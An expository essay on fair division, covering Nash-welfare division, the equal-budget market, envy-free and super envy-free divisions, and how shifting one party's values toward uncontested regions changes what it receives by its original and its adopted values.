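# Shifting Values Toward Uncontested Resources as a Form of Cooperation

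## Dividing resources among rival value systems

Fair division is the study of how to share a resource among parties who value its parts differently. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, trace the cut-and-choose method to Hesiod's *Theogony* and the mathematical study of fair division to Hugo Steinhaus's work during the Second World War. Researchers usually take the parties' preferences as fixed and look for a good way to divide the resource, but one can also fix the method of division and ask what happens when a party's preferences change.

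Suppose two value systems must divide two regions, A and B, and both prefer A. If one comes to prefer B instead, the other seems to gain because it faces less competition for A. The system that changed will probably end up with more of B and less of A. This may be a very good outcome by its new values but only a concession to its rival by its old ones. If it had instead come to value A even more, it might have taken some of A from its rival. These effects also depend on how the regions are divided. If each region is always split equally, changing either system's values doesn't change the allocation.

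Little work seems to address this question directly, but several literatures bear on it. Mathematicians and economists have proved results about how each party's share depends on the parties' valuations, and how much a party can gain by lying about its own. Game theorists have modelled players who choose their own preferences. Philosophers have written about trade between people with opposed moral views, and about whether satisfying a changed preference makes anyone better off.

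### Value systems, regions and valuations

A value system is any party to a division, such as a person, a group or a moral view, that has its own ranking of how resources should be used. A region is a part of the stock to be divided. Regions can differ in place, time or type, so a field and an hour of broadcast time are both regions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how groups with different moral views might bargain over the far future, describes some groups that might want star systems with habitable planets, some that might care most about our own solar system, and some that might want their resources sooner than others do.

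Each value system has a valuation, a set of numbers that says how much each region is worth to it. The numbers add up to 1 over everything on the table, so a value of 0.9 for a region means that nine tenths of all the system could hope for lies there. Valuations are also additive: a share is worth the sum of its parts, and half of a region is worth half as much as the whole. If system *i* receives a fraction *x* of each region, its total is

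*v<sub>i</sub>*(share) = *v<sub>i</sub>*(A) · *x<sub>A</sub>* + *v<sub>i</sub>*(B) · *x<sub>B</sub>* + …

Additivity rules out items that are worth something only together, like a left and a right shoe, but people seem able to work with it in practice. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) points to the websites Spliddit and Adjusted Winner, where visitors give an additive valuation by spreading 100 points over the items they have to divide. Tens of thousands of people had used these sites since 2014.

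One pair of valuations will serve as the standard example from here on.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| System 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both systems prefer A, so A is contested. System 1 hardly cares about anything else, while system 2 would be fairly content with B. B is close to uncontested for system 2, because system 1 puts only a tenth of its value there. Each row of the table compares the regions for a single system, so the table doesn't show whether system 1 wants A more intensely than system 2 does.

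### Standards for a good division

A division among *n* value systems is proportional when each gets at least 1/*n* of the total by its own valuation. It is envy-free when no system prefers another's share to its own.

When two parties divide the whole stock, the division is envy-free exactly when it is proportional. If a system values the whole stock at 1 and its own share at *s*, it values its rival's share at 1 − *s*, so it has no envy exactly when *s* is at least 1/2, the proportional minimum. With three or more parties, an envy-free division of the whole stock is still proportional. Each system values its own share at least as highly as each of the *n* shares, and those values add up to 1, so its own share is worth at least 1/*n* to it. But a proportional division may not be envy-free. *Between Proportionnality and Envy-Freeness* (Chèze, 2025) gives an example with four players in which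 three value their own shares at 1/3 and the fourth values its own at 2/3, all above the 1/4 that proportionality requires. The first three value the fourth player's share at 2/3, so they envy it.

Many divisions satisfy both standards. Giving every party an equal share of every region is proportional and envy-free whatever the valuations are, but it is often wasteful. If one party values only region A and another values only region B, each would willingly give up its half of the region it doesn't value. A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement, and a division that allows no Pareto improvement is Pareto-efficient. The equal split is a useful floor. It gives each party a value of 1/*n*, so the parties' values sum to 1, and any combined value above 1 is the joint surplus. One can measure the surplus by the sum or the product of the parties'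 values, and more surplus is available when their valuations differ.

Maximizing the sum of the parties' values captures the whole surplus by giving each region to whoever values it most, but it can leave a party with nothing. Suppose one party cares only about A, another cares only about B, and a third values each at 0.5. The sum is largest, at 2, when the first party gets all of A and the second gets all of B, leaving no share for the third.

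Nash-welfare division maximizes the product of the parties' values instead. A single zero makes the product zero, so this rule never shuts out a party that it could have served. In the example, it gives the first party two thirds of A, the second two thirds of B, and the third the remaining third of each. Their values are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Bringing the third party up to its proportional share lowers the sum from 2 to 5/3. Brânzei and colleagues describe maximizing the product as a compromise between maximizing the sum, which can neglect unhappy parties, and maximizing the worst-off party's value, which can be very inefficient.

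Multiplying all of one party's numbers by ten also multiplies the product for every possible division by ten, so the best division stays the same. This matters once values can change, because a system that comes to care more about everything, in the same proportions, gets nothing extra. Only a change in how much it values some regions relative to others can alter the outcome.

Some other rules that respond to valuations behave oddly. In an example from *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015), Alice and Bob divide a river bank by cutting and choosing, and Bob gets a piece worth about 7.5 to him. When the bank grows by a fifth, Alice cuts in a different place and the better piece is worth only about 6.1 to Bob, so he loses because there is more to share. Under such a rule, it would be hard to separate the effects of a change in values from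 the effects of the rule itself. The paper shows that Nash-welfare division does not have this fault. It also shows that, among rules that maximize a sum of some increasing function of the parties' values, Nash-welfare division is the only one that is proportional, never hurts anyone when the stock grows, and always determines how much value each party gets.

### The equal-budget market

Maximizing the product over all possible divisions is equivalent to running a market, which is much easier to reason about. Every party gets the same budget, say 1 unit of a money that has no other use, and every region gets a price. Each party spends its budget on whatever gives it the most value per unit of money. A region's price rises if the parties want more of it than there is, and falls if some of it stays unsold. The process ends when the parties have bought everything and spent all their money. The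 divisions this market reaches are exactly those that maximize Nash welfare, an equivalence that *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses in its proofs.

In the last example, prices lead the three parties to the Nash-welfare division again. If each region cost 1, the first party could buy all of A and the second all of B, but the third would have 1 unit left to spend and nothing to buy, so prices must rise. The parties have 3 units of money in total and want the two regions symmetrically, so each region's price settles at 1.5. The first party can then buy two thirds of A, and the second two thirds of B. The third party, indifferent between the regions at equal prices, spends half a unit on each and gets the remaining third of both.

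The two procedures agree because maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms. If a party's share is worth *V* to it, a small extra piece worth *d* raises the logarithm of *V* by about *d*/*V*. At the maximum, each piece must belong to a party for whom *d*/*V* is largest, since otherwise moving the piece would raise the sum. Let the price of the piece be that largest ratio. The prices of a party's own pieces then add up to *V*/*V* = 1, which is its budget. No piece costs less than *d*/*V*, so a party with 1 unit of money cannot buy pieces worth more than *V* to it, and its share is the best it can afford.

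Because everyone has the same budget, each party could have bought any other party's share but chose their own, so the division is envy-free and hence proportional. It is also Pareto-efficient, provided that parties buy only what gives them the best value for money. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show why this condition is necessary with an example. Alice already has everything she wants and spends the rest of her budget on a slice that is worthless to her. Bob would like that slice, but it gives him less value for money than the one he bought. Both have the best share they can afford, yet giving Alice's extra slice to Bob would be a Pareto improvement.

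If a party in this market gets none of a region, it can lower the value it puts on that region without changing the division. Bogomolnaia and colleagues call this property Independence of Lost Bids and use it to single out the market from other efficient rules. It means that a system that loses interest in a region sometimes frees up nothing for its rivals, because it wasn't getting any of that region anyway.

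Giving the parties equal budgets assumes that they have equal power. Brânzei and colleagues also treat unequal budgets, where the market maximizes a product in which each party's value has its budget as an exponent, so richer parties count for more. The guarantees also assume that resources can be divided. When two parties want a single object that can't be split, giving it to either one leaves the other envious, and the guarantees become approximate. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) considers rules for indivisible goods that judge a division only by how much value each party gets. It proves that maximizing the product is the only such rule under which envy always disappears once some fixed number of goods is removed from the other party's bundle.

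### Original values, adopted values and false reports

When a system changes its own values, its original values are the valuation it had before the change, and its adopted values are the valuation it has afterwards. The market uses the adopted values.

A system specializes when it shifts its values toward uncontested regions and away from what rivals want. System 2 would specialize if it went from 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B to, say, 0.3 and 0.7. A system imitates when it shifts its values toward a rival's. If system 2 went to 0.8 and 0.2 instead, its values would be closer to system 1's, and its extra demand would raise the price of A, which system 1 wants. Whether a shift is specialization or imitation depends on the rival's values as well as the direction of the shift. If system 1 went from 0.9 on A to 0.7, it would move toward B, but also toward system 2's current values.

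Both kinds of change alter what the system wants. System 2 could also keep its wants and report different numbers. The market's division depends only on the reported numbers, so a lie and a sincere change of values that produce the same numbers lead to the same division. But a system that lied about valuing B highly still wants A, and will try to trade B for A as soon as the rival is willing, whereas a system that sincerely changed its values has no wish to make that trade.

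Economists who study lying score the result by the liar's true valuation, and Huang and colleagues do the same when they compare what a party gets by misreporting with what it would have got by being honest. The arithmetic is the same when a party really changes its values and the result is scored by its original valuation. A theorem that limits how much a party can gain by lying therefore also limits how much it can gain, by its original values, from a real change, if the other parties stay as they are. The theorem doesn't limit the gain measured by the new values, because a liar hasn't adopted any.

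The term "Pareto improvement" also needs care, because it normally compares two divisions under fixed valuations, and here the valuations change too. A shift can leave both systems better off by their adopted values but one of them worse off by its original values. The market's efficiency guarantee likewise applies to the adopted values. By their original values, both systems might still gain from trading parts of their shares.

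## Why differing values leave more for everyone

The equal split gives each of *n* value systems exactly 1/*n*. In *How to Cut a Cake Fairly* (1961), the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier proved that if any two of the valuations differ, some division gives every value system strictly more than 1/*n*, provided that the stock can be cut as finely as needed.

In the standard two-party example, system 1 values region A at 0.9 and system 2 values it at 0.6. System 1 needs a little over 0.556 of A for its share to be worth more than one half. If system 2 takes all of B, which is worth 0.4 to it, it needs only a little over 0.167 of A to do the same. Together they need about 0.722 of A, so more than a quarter of A is left over to make them both better off. If system 1 gets 0.7 of A and system 2 gets the rest, system 1's share is worth 0.63 and system 2's is worth 0.58.

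With more than two parties, everyone can gain even if only one party's values differ from the rest. Suppose two systems each value A and B at 0.5 and a third wants only A. If the third takes 0.4 of A, the remaining 0.6 of A and all of B are worth 0.8 to either of the others. They can split this evenly, so all three systems get 0.4 instead of the 1/3 they would get from an equal split of both resources.

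### How much more everyone can get

Elton, Hill and Kertz (1986), in *Optimal-Partitioning Inequalities for Nonatomic Probability Measures*, worked out how far above 1/*n* the parties' shares can go by relating two quantities. The maximum total value, M, is the sum of the parties' values when every part goes to whoever values it most. The guaranteed share, v\*, is the worst-off party's value in the division that makes that value as large as possible.

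Elton and colleagues call M the "cooperative" value, because the parties pool what they get, and v\* the "noncooperative" one. For any *n* valuations, they proved that

1/(*n* + 1 − M) ≤ v\* ≤ M/*n*

The upper bound is easy to prove because the worst-off party never has more than the average, and the parties' values never add up to more than M. The proof of the lower bound takes up most of the paper.

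When all the valuations are identical, M = 1 and both bounds equal 1/*n*, so nobody can gain without someone else falling below an equal share. When no two parties value the same part, M = *n* and both bounds equal 1, so everyone can get everything they value. M is greater than 1 exactly when at least two valuations differ, and the lower bound then exceeds 1/*n*, which implies Dubins and Spanier's theorem.

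In between, v\* also depends on how the differences are spread among the parties. In the example with one dissenter, the highest values for A and B are 1 and 0.5, so M = 1.5. The bounds are 0.4 and 0.5, and v\* equals the lower one. Now suppose each of three systems puts 0.25 on a region the other two don't want and 0.75 on a region all three want. M is again 1.5, but each system can have its private region and a third of the common one, so v\* is 0.5, the upper bound. Elton and colleagues use examples like these to show that M alone isn't enough to tighten either bound. For a given amount of difference, the worst-off party can do better if everyone has something of its own than if one party differs from the rest.

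### Why averaging lowers the guaranteed share

The proof of the lower bound starts from the fact that averaging can lower v\* but never raise it. Averaging here means that each party spreads its total value for a block of regions evenly over the block. If a division of the averaged stock gives a party 30% of the block, the parties can go back to their real valuations and give it 30% of every region in the block, which is worth exactly as much to it. They can therefore guarantee at least as much with their real valuations, and they may do better by giving each party more of the regions it especially likes. In the standard example, averaging over A and B makes the two valuations identical and lowers v\* to 0.5.

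Elton and colleagues then group the parts of the stock into blocks by which party values them most, and average the valuations within each block. M stays the same, because each block is still worth as much as before to its top valuer, while v\* can only fall. So if the lower bound holds for the averaged valuations, it also holds for the real ones. This reduces a stock of any complexity to at most *n* blocks.

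The rest is an induction on the number of parties. Any party whose own block is worth at least 1/(*n* + 1 − M) to it takes a piece of the block worth exactly that much and leaves. At least one party can always do this, because the blocks are worth M/*n* on average to their top valuers, and M/*n* is never below 1/(*n* + 1 − M). The remaining parties divide what is left, and the hard part is showing that it is enough for them. Elton and colleagues construct substitute valuations for these parties that agree on the pieces already taken and never exceed the real valuations on the rest. They can then apply the theorem for fewer parties.

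### Two value systems and two regions

Let system 1 value A at *a* and system 2 value it at *b*, with *a* at least as large as *b*. System 1 is then the top valuer of A, and system 2 is the top valuer of B, which it values at 1 − *b*. So

M = *a* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + (*a* − *b*)

M is 1 plus the difference between their values for A. In the standard example, M is 1 + (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.3, so the lower bound is 1/(3 − 1.3), or about 0.588, and the upper bound is 1.3/2 = 0.65.

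v\* is the value of each share when system 1 gets a fraction *x* of A and system 2 gets the rest of A and all of B, with *x* chosen so that the two shares are equally valuable. Then *ax* = 1 − *bx*, so *x* = 1/(*a* + *b*) and v\* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). This works when *a* + *b* is at least 1, since otherwise *x* would be more than 1. In the standard example, system 1 gets two thirds of A, system 2 gets the other third and all of B, and each share is worth 0.6.

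A weighted sum confirms that no division can give both systems more than 0.6. If system 1's values are weighted by 0.4 and system 2's by 0.6, A is worth 0.36 to either system, and B is worth 0.04 to system 1 and 0.24 to system 2. The weighted total is therefore at most 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. Because the weights sum to 1, the total would be higher than that if both systems had more than 0.6. Elton and colleagues show that some choice of weights always makes the highest possible total exactly v\*. Nash-welfare division would instead give system 1 a share it values at 0.75 and system 2 a share it values at 0.5.

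The next table keeps system 1's value for A at 0.9 and varies system 2's.

| System 2's value for A | M | Lower bound | v\* | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.588 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.625 | 0.643 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.833 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The further apart the two valuations are, the more both systems can get. When system 2's weight on A is 0.1, the valuations are mirror images, and each system gets all of its favorite region. When it is 0.9, the valuations are identical, and neither system can get more than half the value without leaving the other with less than half. Caring more about B doesn't help by itself. If system 1's weight on A fell from 0.9 to 0.7 while system 2's stayed at 0.6, the valuations would be closer together, and v\* would fall from 0.6 to 0.538.

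The regions need not have sharp borders. Elton and colleagues give an example in which the stock lies along a line from 0 to 1. One party values every part of the line equally, while the value the other places on it rises steadily from zero at the left end. M is 1.25 and the bounds are 0.571 and 0.625. The best they can do is cut the line at about 0.618 and give the left piece to the first party, which makes each share worth about 0.618 to its owner.

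The lower bound becomes sharper if one also knows *u*, the largest value that any single party gets when every part goes to its top valuer. Dall'Aglio and Di Luca (2015), in *Bounds for α-Optimal Partitioning of a Measurable Space*, describe a bound that Legut found in 1988. When the parties have equal claims, it comes to

v\* ≥ *u*/(*nu* + 1 − M)

In the standard example, *u* is 0.9 and the bound is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, which equals v\*. The formula comes from mixing divisions. Giving A to system 1 and B to system 2 yields values of 0.9 and 0.4, and giving everything to system 2 yields 0 and 1. Mixing two thirds of the first division with one third of the second gives each system 0.6. With more parties, one mixes in a little of the division that gives everything to a party that is behind, and does this for each such party until all are level. Elton and colleagues' bound is the case where *u* =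 1, the worst case.

Dall'Aglio and Di Luca improve on this by mixing several divisions, each of which maximizes a differently weighted total. In one of their examples, three parties share a line. The first values the whole line evenly, the second prefers the right end, and the third prefers a stretch near the left end. Giving each part to the party that values it most produces M = 1.66, but the first party gets only 0.05, while the others get 0.75 and 0.86. The highest share that all three can be guaranteed is about 0.496, almost half of what each wants.

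### When nobody envies anyone

With two parties, a division that gives each of them v\* is always envy-free, because v\* is at least one half. With *n* > 2 parties, a division is called super envy-free if each party values its own share at more than 1/*n* and every other share at less than 1/*n*, which is a stronger condition than either proportionality or envy-freeness. Barbanel (1996), in *Super envy-free cake division and independence of measures*, proved that such a division exists exactly when the valuations are linearly independent, meaning that no valuation is a weighted combination of the others.

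Suppose X values A and B at 0.8 and 0.2, Y values them at 0.2 and 0.8, and Z values them at 0.5 each. All three valuations differ, but Z's is the average of the other two. In a super envy-free division, X and Y would both have to value Z's share at less than 1/3. Z's value for that share is the average of theirs, so Z would also value it at less than 1/3, which is less than a proportional share.

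The three can still avoid envy. If X gets 0.6 of A, Y gets 0.6 of B, and Z gets 0.4 of each, X values its own share at 0.48, Z's at 0.4 and Y's at 0.12. Z values its own share at 0.4 and the other two at 0.3 each. Everyone strictly prefers its own share, but X thinks that Z got more than a third of the total value. As Chèze explains, Barbanel showed that divisions in which everyone strictly prefers its own share exist exactly when no two valuations are the same. Chèze extends this result to groups of *k* parties. If every such group contains two parties with different valuations, some division gives each party more than the average share, by its own valuation, in every group of *k* to which it belongs. If six parties form three pairs, with identical valuations within each pair and different valuations between pairs, such a division exists for groups of three but not for groups of two.

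Suppose there is also a region C that X and Y don't want, and Z values A, B and C at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The valuations are now independent. Z gets all of C and 0.3 of both A and B, X gets the rest of A, and Y gets the rest of B. X and Y then value their own shares at 0.56 and Z's at only 0.3, while Z values its own share at 0.37 and each of theirs at 0.315. Adding one small uncontested region was enough to let each party value its own share at more than a third of the total and each other share at less than a third.

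The margin can't be large, though. X and Y can each value Z's share at no more than 1/3, so Z can value it at no more than 1/3 plus two thirds of the value Z puts on C. If Z put 0.01 on C instead of 0.1, its share could be worth at most 0.34 to it. Barbanel's theorem doesn't give the size of the margin, but *How to cut a cake with a gram matrix* (2017) contains a new proof with an explicit bound for a more general kind of division.

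Webb's *An algorithm for super envy-free cake division* (1999) gave a method for constructing these divisions, and Chèze's *Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2021) sets it out step by step. The method adjusts the equal split so that every party values its own share at 1/*n* + δ, for a chosen margin δ, and every other share at slightly less than 1/*n*. Each share must then satisfy *n* equations, one for each party's valuation of it. If there are *n* regions, the unknowns are the *n* fractions of those regions that make up the share, and independent valuations guarantee exactly one solution.

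For both systems to get 0.5 + δ in the standard example, system 1 must value its own share at 0.5 + δ, and system 2 must value that same share at 0.5 − δ. Solving the two equations gives system 1 a fraction 0.5 + 5δ/3 of A and 0.5 − 5δ of B. As δ grows, system 1 trades away its half of B for more of A, until it runs out of B at δ = 0.1 and both systems get 0.6. When the two valuations are closer, the same gain takes a larger exchange. If system 2 had valued A at 0.85, for example, system 1's fraction of B would have been 0.5 − 35δ, so δ could have been at most about 0.014.

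A party may value some parts of a region more than others, so in practice someone has to ask the parties how much particular pieces are worth to them. Mehra and Psomas (2025), in *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting*, proved that no limit on the number of questions based only on the number of parties is always enough to find a super envy-free division, even if values of exactly 1/*n* are allowed. Approximate versions need only a limited number. Chèze (2021) shows that when the parties' values are random and independent of one another, the chance that finding an envy-free division takes more than *n*<sup>12</sup> questions approaches zero as *n* grows.

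With three or more parties, the division that reaches v\* may leave some of them envious. *N-Person Cake-Cutting* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2011) gives an example in which P, Q and R share a line. P cares most about the two ends and not at all about the exact middle, Q has similar but milder tastes, and R values every part equally. The best guaranteed share is 0.403, and the division that reaches it gives P a strip at each end, Q the strips next to those, and R the middle. P cares so much about the ends that it needs only 23% of the line to reach 0.403, while Q gets 37%. But P values Q's strips at 0.435, so it envies Q.

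The envy-free division with the highest total gives P 0.425, Q 0.334 and R 0.456, so Q bears most of the loss from removing P's envy. A different division gives each of them 0.387 without envy, but it isn't Pareto-efficient. Brams and colleagues prove that for any number of parties above two, there are valuations for which no division is efficient, envy-free and equally valuable to everyone. *Two-Person Cake-Cutting* (Barbanel and Brams, 2011) shows that such a division always exists for two parties. Since Nash-welfare division is always efficient and envy-free, it can't always give three or more parties equally valuable shares.

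### Different values and changed values

These theorems compare groups whose members hold different values. A group with values of 0.9 and 0.5 for A can guarantee its members 0.643 each, while a group with values of 0.9 and 0.6 can guarantee only 0.6. Each figure is based on the values the group's members actually hold, and nobody's values have changed. This doesn't mean that a member of the second group would gain by joining the first.

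Suppose that system 2 changes its value for A from 0.6 to 0.5, and that the two systems use the division that reaches v\* both before and after. System 2 keeps all of B, but its share of A falls from a third to two sevenths. What it gets is now worth 0.643 by its adopted values but 0.571 by its original values, down from 0.6. If system 2 lowers its value for A to 0.1, it gets only B, which is worth 0.9 by its adopted values and 0.4 by its original ones, less than the 0.5 it would have got from an equal split. The value of system 1's share, by its unchanged values, rises from 0.6 to 0.643 in the first case and to 0.9 in the second. System 2 already had all of B, so when it values A less, it gives up some or all of its share of A and gets nothing in return that it originally wanted.

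The same is true of Z in the three-party example. If Z had started with 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B and then moved a tenth of its value to C, its new share would be worth 0.37 by its adopted values but only 0.3 by its original ones, which is less than a third. Whether Z has gained depends on whether satisfying an adopted value counts as a gain, and we can't determine that from the mathematics of division.

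Moving toward the rival's values has less predictable results. If system 2 raises its weight on A from 0.6 to 0.9, the most either system can be guaranteed is 0.5, but many divisions give both systems 0.5. System 2 might get all of B and four ninths of A, or five ninths of A and none of B. By its original values, the first is worth 0.667 and the second 0.333. The theorems show that a division worth v\* to everyone exists, but what a system gets depends on the rule the parties use to choose one.

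## What one side's shift does in a Nash-welfare division

Nash-welfare division always determines how much each share is worth to its owner, so one can calculate a shift's effect exactly. With two systems and two regions, the equal-budget market makes the calculation short.

### Prices and shares with two regions

System 1 values region A at *a* and system 2 values it at *b*, with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ 1/2, so neither prefers region B. Each has 1 unit of money, so the prices of the two regions add up to 2. System 2 then changes its value for A from *b* to *b′* and its value for B to 1 − *b′*, while system 1's values stay the same. The prices depend only on *a* and *b′*, and *b* is used only to score the result.

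Suppose first that *b′* lies between 1/2 and *a*, and that system 2 buys some of each region. Both regions must then offer it the same value for money, so their prices are in the ratio of *b′* to 1 − *b′*. A costs 2*b′* and B costs 2 − 2*b′*. System 1 cares at least as much about A as system 2 does, so A is at least as good a buy for it as B. It spends its whole budget on A and gets a fraction 1/(2*b′*) of it. System 2 buys the rest of A for 2*b′* − 1 and all of B for 2 − 2*b′*, which adds up to its budget of 1. Both regions are fully sold and both budgets are spent, so these are the market's prices.

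System 1's share is worth *a*/(2*b′*) to it. System 2 has everything except the part of A that system 1 bought, so its share is worth

1 − *b*/(2*b′*) by its original values, and 1 − *b′*/(2*b′*) = 1/2 by its adopted values.

If *b′* is below 1/2, these formulas would give system 1 more than the whole of A. Instead, each region costs 1, system 1 buys A, and system 2 buys B. System 1's share is then worth *a*, and system 2's is worth 1 − *b* by its original values and 1 − *b′* by its adopted ones.

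By Independence of Lost Bids, once system 2 has stopped buying A, losing further interest in A doesn't change the division. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) shows that the division stays the same exactly as long as the region a party isn't buying offers it no better value for money than what it does buy. Here both regions have a price of 1, so the limit is where system 2 likes them equally, at *b′* = 1/2.

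### The standard example

In the standard example, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6. If neither system changes, A costs 1.2 and B costs 0.8. System 1 buys five sixths of A, worth 0.75 to it. System 2 gets the other sixth and all of B, worth 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

If system 2 lowers its value for A to 0.5, both prices become 1. System 1 gets all of A, worth 0.9 to it, and system 2 gets only B, worth 0.4 by its original values. System 2 was already the only buyer of B and got all of it, so valuing B more just raises the price it pays for B from 0.8 to 1. That leaves system 2 with no money for A, which becomes cheaper for system 1.

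Before the shift, system 2 was buying some of each region, so the prices matched its valuation, and half of all the money bought exactly half of everything it valued. The whole joint surplus of 0.25, measured by the sum, went to system 1. Any shift toward B therefore takes system 2 below one half by its original values, and by those values it would envy system 1. After the shift to 0.5, system 2 holds a region it originally valued at 0.4, while system 1 holds one that system 2 originally valued at 0.6.

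Bogomolnaia and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the market. In their clearest example, nine of ten parties each want only one region, a different one for each, and the tenth likes all nine regions equally. The market gives each of the nine parties 0.9 of its region and gives the flexible party a tenth of everything, the same as an equal split. A rule that equalizes the parties' shares as far as possible would give everyone half of what they value. Under that rule, a shift to 0.5 in the standard example would still leave system 2 with more than half by its original values, which Nash-welfare division would not.

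A small shift doesn't help system 2 by its adopted values either. For any *b′* from 0.5 to 0.6, its share is worth exactly 0.5 by those values, because the prices move with its valuation. It gets more than half of what it wants only when it comes to prefer B. At *b′* = 0.1, it gets B, as it did at 0.5, but B is now worth 0.9 by its adopted values, the same as system 1's share is worth to system 1. By system 2's original values, B is still worth 0.4.

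System 2 could have reached the same outcomes by keeping its original values and giving system 1 money. If it had kept its value of 0.6 for A and given system 1 a fifth of its budget, the prices would have stayed at 1.2 and 0.8. System 1 would have had 1.2 to spend, the price of A, and system 2 would have bought B with its remaining 0.8. In general, a shift from *b* to a value *b′* of at least 1/2 is equivalent to a gift of *b*/*b′* − 1. In *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market*, Adsul, Babu and colleagues (2010) find something similar when two buyers both misstate their values. At every equilibrium of that game, the misstatements have the same effect as a change in the buyers' budgets.

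### When the shift costs nothing

System 2's loss depends on how much it originally valued A. If it shifts its values entirely to B, its share, measured by its original values, falls from 1/2 to 1 − *b*, a loss of *b* − 1/2. System 1 gains *a*/*b* times that amount. A system that was originally indifferent between the regions (*b* = 1/2) loses nothing by specializing.

Suppose both systems value regions A and B at 0.5 each. Nash-welfare division gives each of them a share worth 0.5. If system 1 then comes to care only about A, and system 2 only about B, the division gives each system the region it now wants. Each system's share is worth 1 by its adopted values and still 0.5 by its original values, by which neither would prefer the other's region. The same holds for any number of systems. If ten systems are indifferent among ten equal regions and each comes to care only about a different one,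 each goes from a tenth of what it wants to all of it, and still has a tenth by its original values.

This result depends on exact indifference between A and B. If both systems value A at 0.55 and system 2 shifts its preference to B, the value of system 1's share rises from 0.5 to 0.55, while the value of system 2's share, by its original values, falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The loss is small because system 2 only weakly preferred A.

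The next table collects these cases. System 1 keeps its values except in the last row.

| Values for A at the start (system 1, system 2) | Change | Shares by original values | Sum | Product | Shares by adopted values | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | none | 0.75, 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.75, 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | system 2 to 0.55 | 0.82, 0.45 | 1.27 | 0.372 | 0.82, 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.409 |
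| 0.9, 0.6 | system 2 to 0.5 | 0.90, 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.360 | 0.90, 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.450 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | system 2 to 0.1 | 0.90, 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.360 | 0.90, 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.810 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | none | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | system 2 to 0.1 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.248 | 0.55, 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.495 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | none | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
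| 0.5, 0.5 | system 1 to 1, system 2 to 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.000 |

The sum and the product both rise with every shift in the table when measured by the adopted values. Under the original values, the sum sometimes rises but the product never does, and in every row where one system gains, the other loses.

### Why both systems can't gain by their original values

The pattern in the product holds for every possible shift. If one or both systems change their values and divide the same stock again, any division they reach was already available before the change. Nash-welfare division had picked the division with the largest product by the original values, so the new one can't have a larger product by those values. It also can't leave one system better off and the other no worse off by those values, because that would make the product larger. The original division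 was therefore Pareto-efficient.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of systems or regions, or on the rule the parties use after the shift. For the equal-budget market, the argument is a case of the first theorem of welfare economics, which Adsul and colleagues cite to show that the outcome is always efficient when buyers act on their true values.

There is also a limit to how favorable the exchange can be. Moving from the Nash-welfare division to any other gives each party a gain or loss, and these add up to zero or less when each is measured as a fraction of what that party had before. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) uses this inequality in a study of voters dividing a budget, where it holds for any concave utilities, meaning those in which each further bit of a good adds no more value than the last.

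For additive valuations, the inequality follows from the market's prices, under which a piece worth *d* to a party whose share is worth *V* costs at least *d*/*V*. A new share worth *W* to that party therefore costs at least *W*/*V* at the old prices. All the regions together cost *n*, the total amount of money, so the ratios *W*/*V* add up to at most *n* over all *n* parties. The fractional gains and losses, *W*/*V* − 1, therefore add up to at most zero. The product of the ratios is at most 1, because numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal.

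In the standard example, the shift to 0.5 raises system 1's share by 20%, from 0.75 to 0.9, and lowers system 2's by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4. The product of the shares falls from 0.375 to 0.36, a factor of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. No values system 2 could have adopted would have raised system 1's share by 20% while lowering system 2's by less than 20%.

Therefore, if system 2 loses nothing by its original values when it shifts, a rival whose values haven't changed also gains nothing. If system 2 had started at 0.5 in the standard example, it would already have been getting none of A, so it could have moved to 0.1 without loss, and system 1 would have kept the same 0.9. In the case where two indifferent systems shift without loss, the whole gain also comes from the new values.

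The proof covers all the parties together, so some of them can still gain at the expense of others. In the three-party version of an example from Huang and colleagues, two parties value three regions equally, and a third wants only the last region. Each gets one region, so the first two have 1/3 each and the third has 1. If the first two act as though they wanted only the last region, the market splits it three ways, and they can divide the other two regions between them because no one else claims those. By their original values, each of them now has 4/9, a third more than before, while the third party drops from 1 to 1/3. As proportions of what each party had before, the two gains and the loss add up to zero.

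The proof also assumes that the starting division was efficient. If it wasn't, both sides may be able to gain. Unlike the two-region formulas, the proof doesn't need additive valuations or prices, because it uses only the fact that the original division maximized the product. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) points out that, for more general preferences, maximizing the product and trading from equal shares can lead to different divisions, and that maximizing the product may leave some parties envious.

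### Why the sum can rise anyway

In the standard example, the sum of the two original values rose from 1.25 to 1.30, even though their product fell. System 1 started with more, so its 20% gain added 0.15, while system 2's 20% loss subtracted 0.1.

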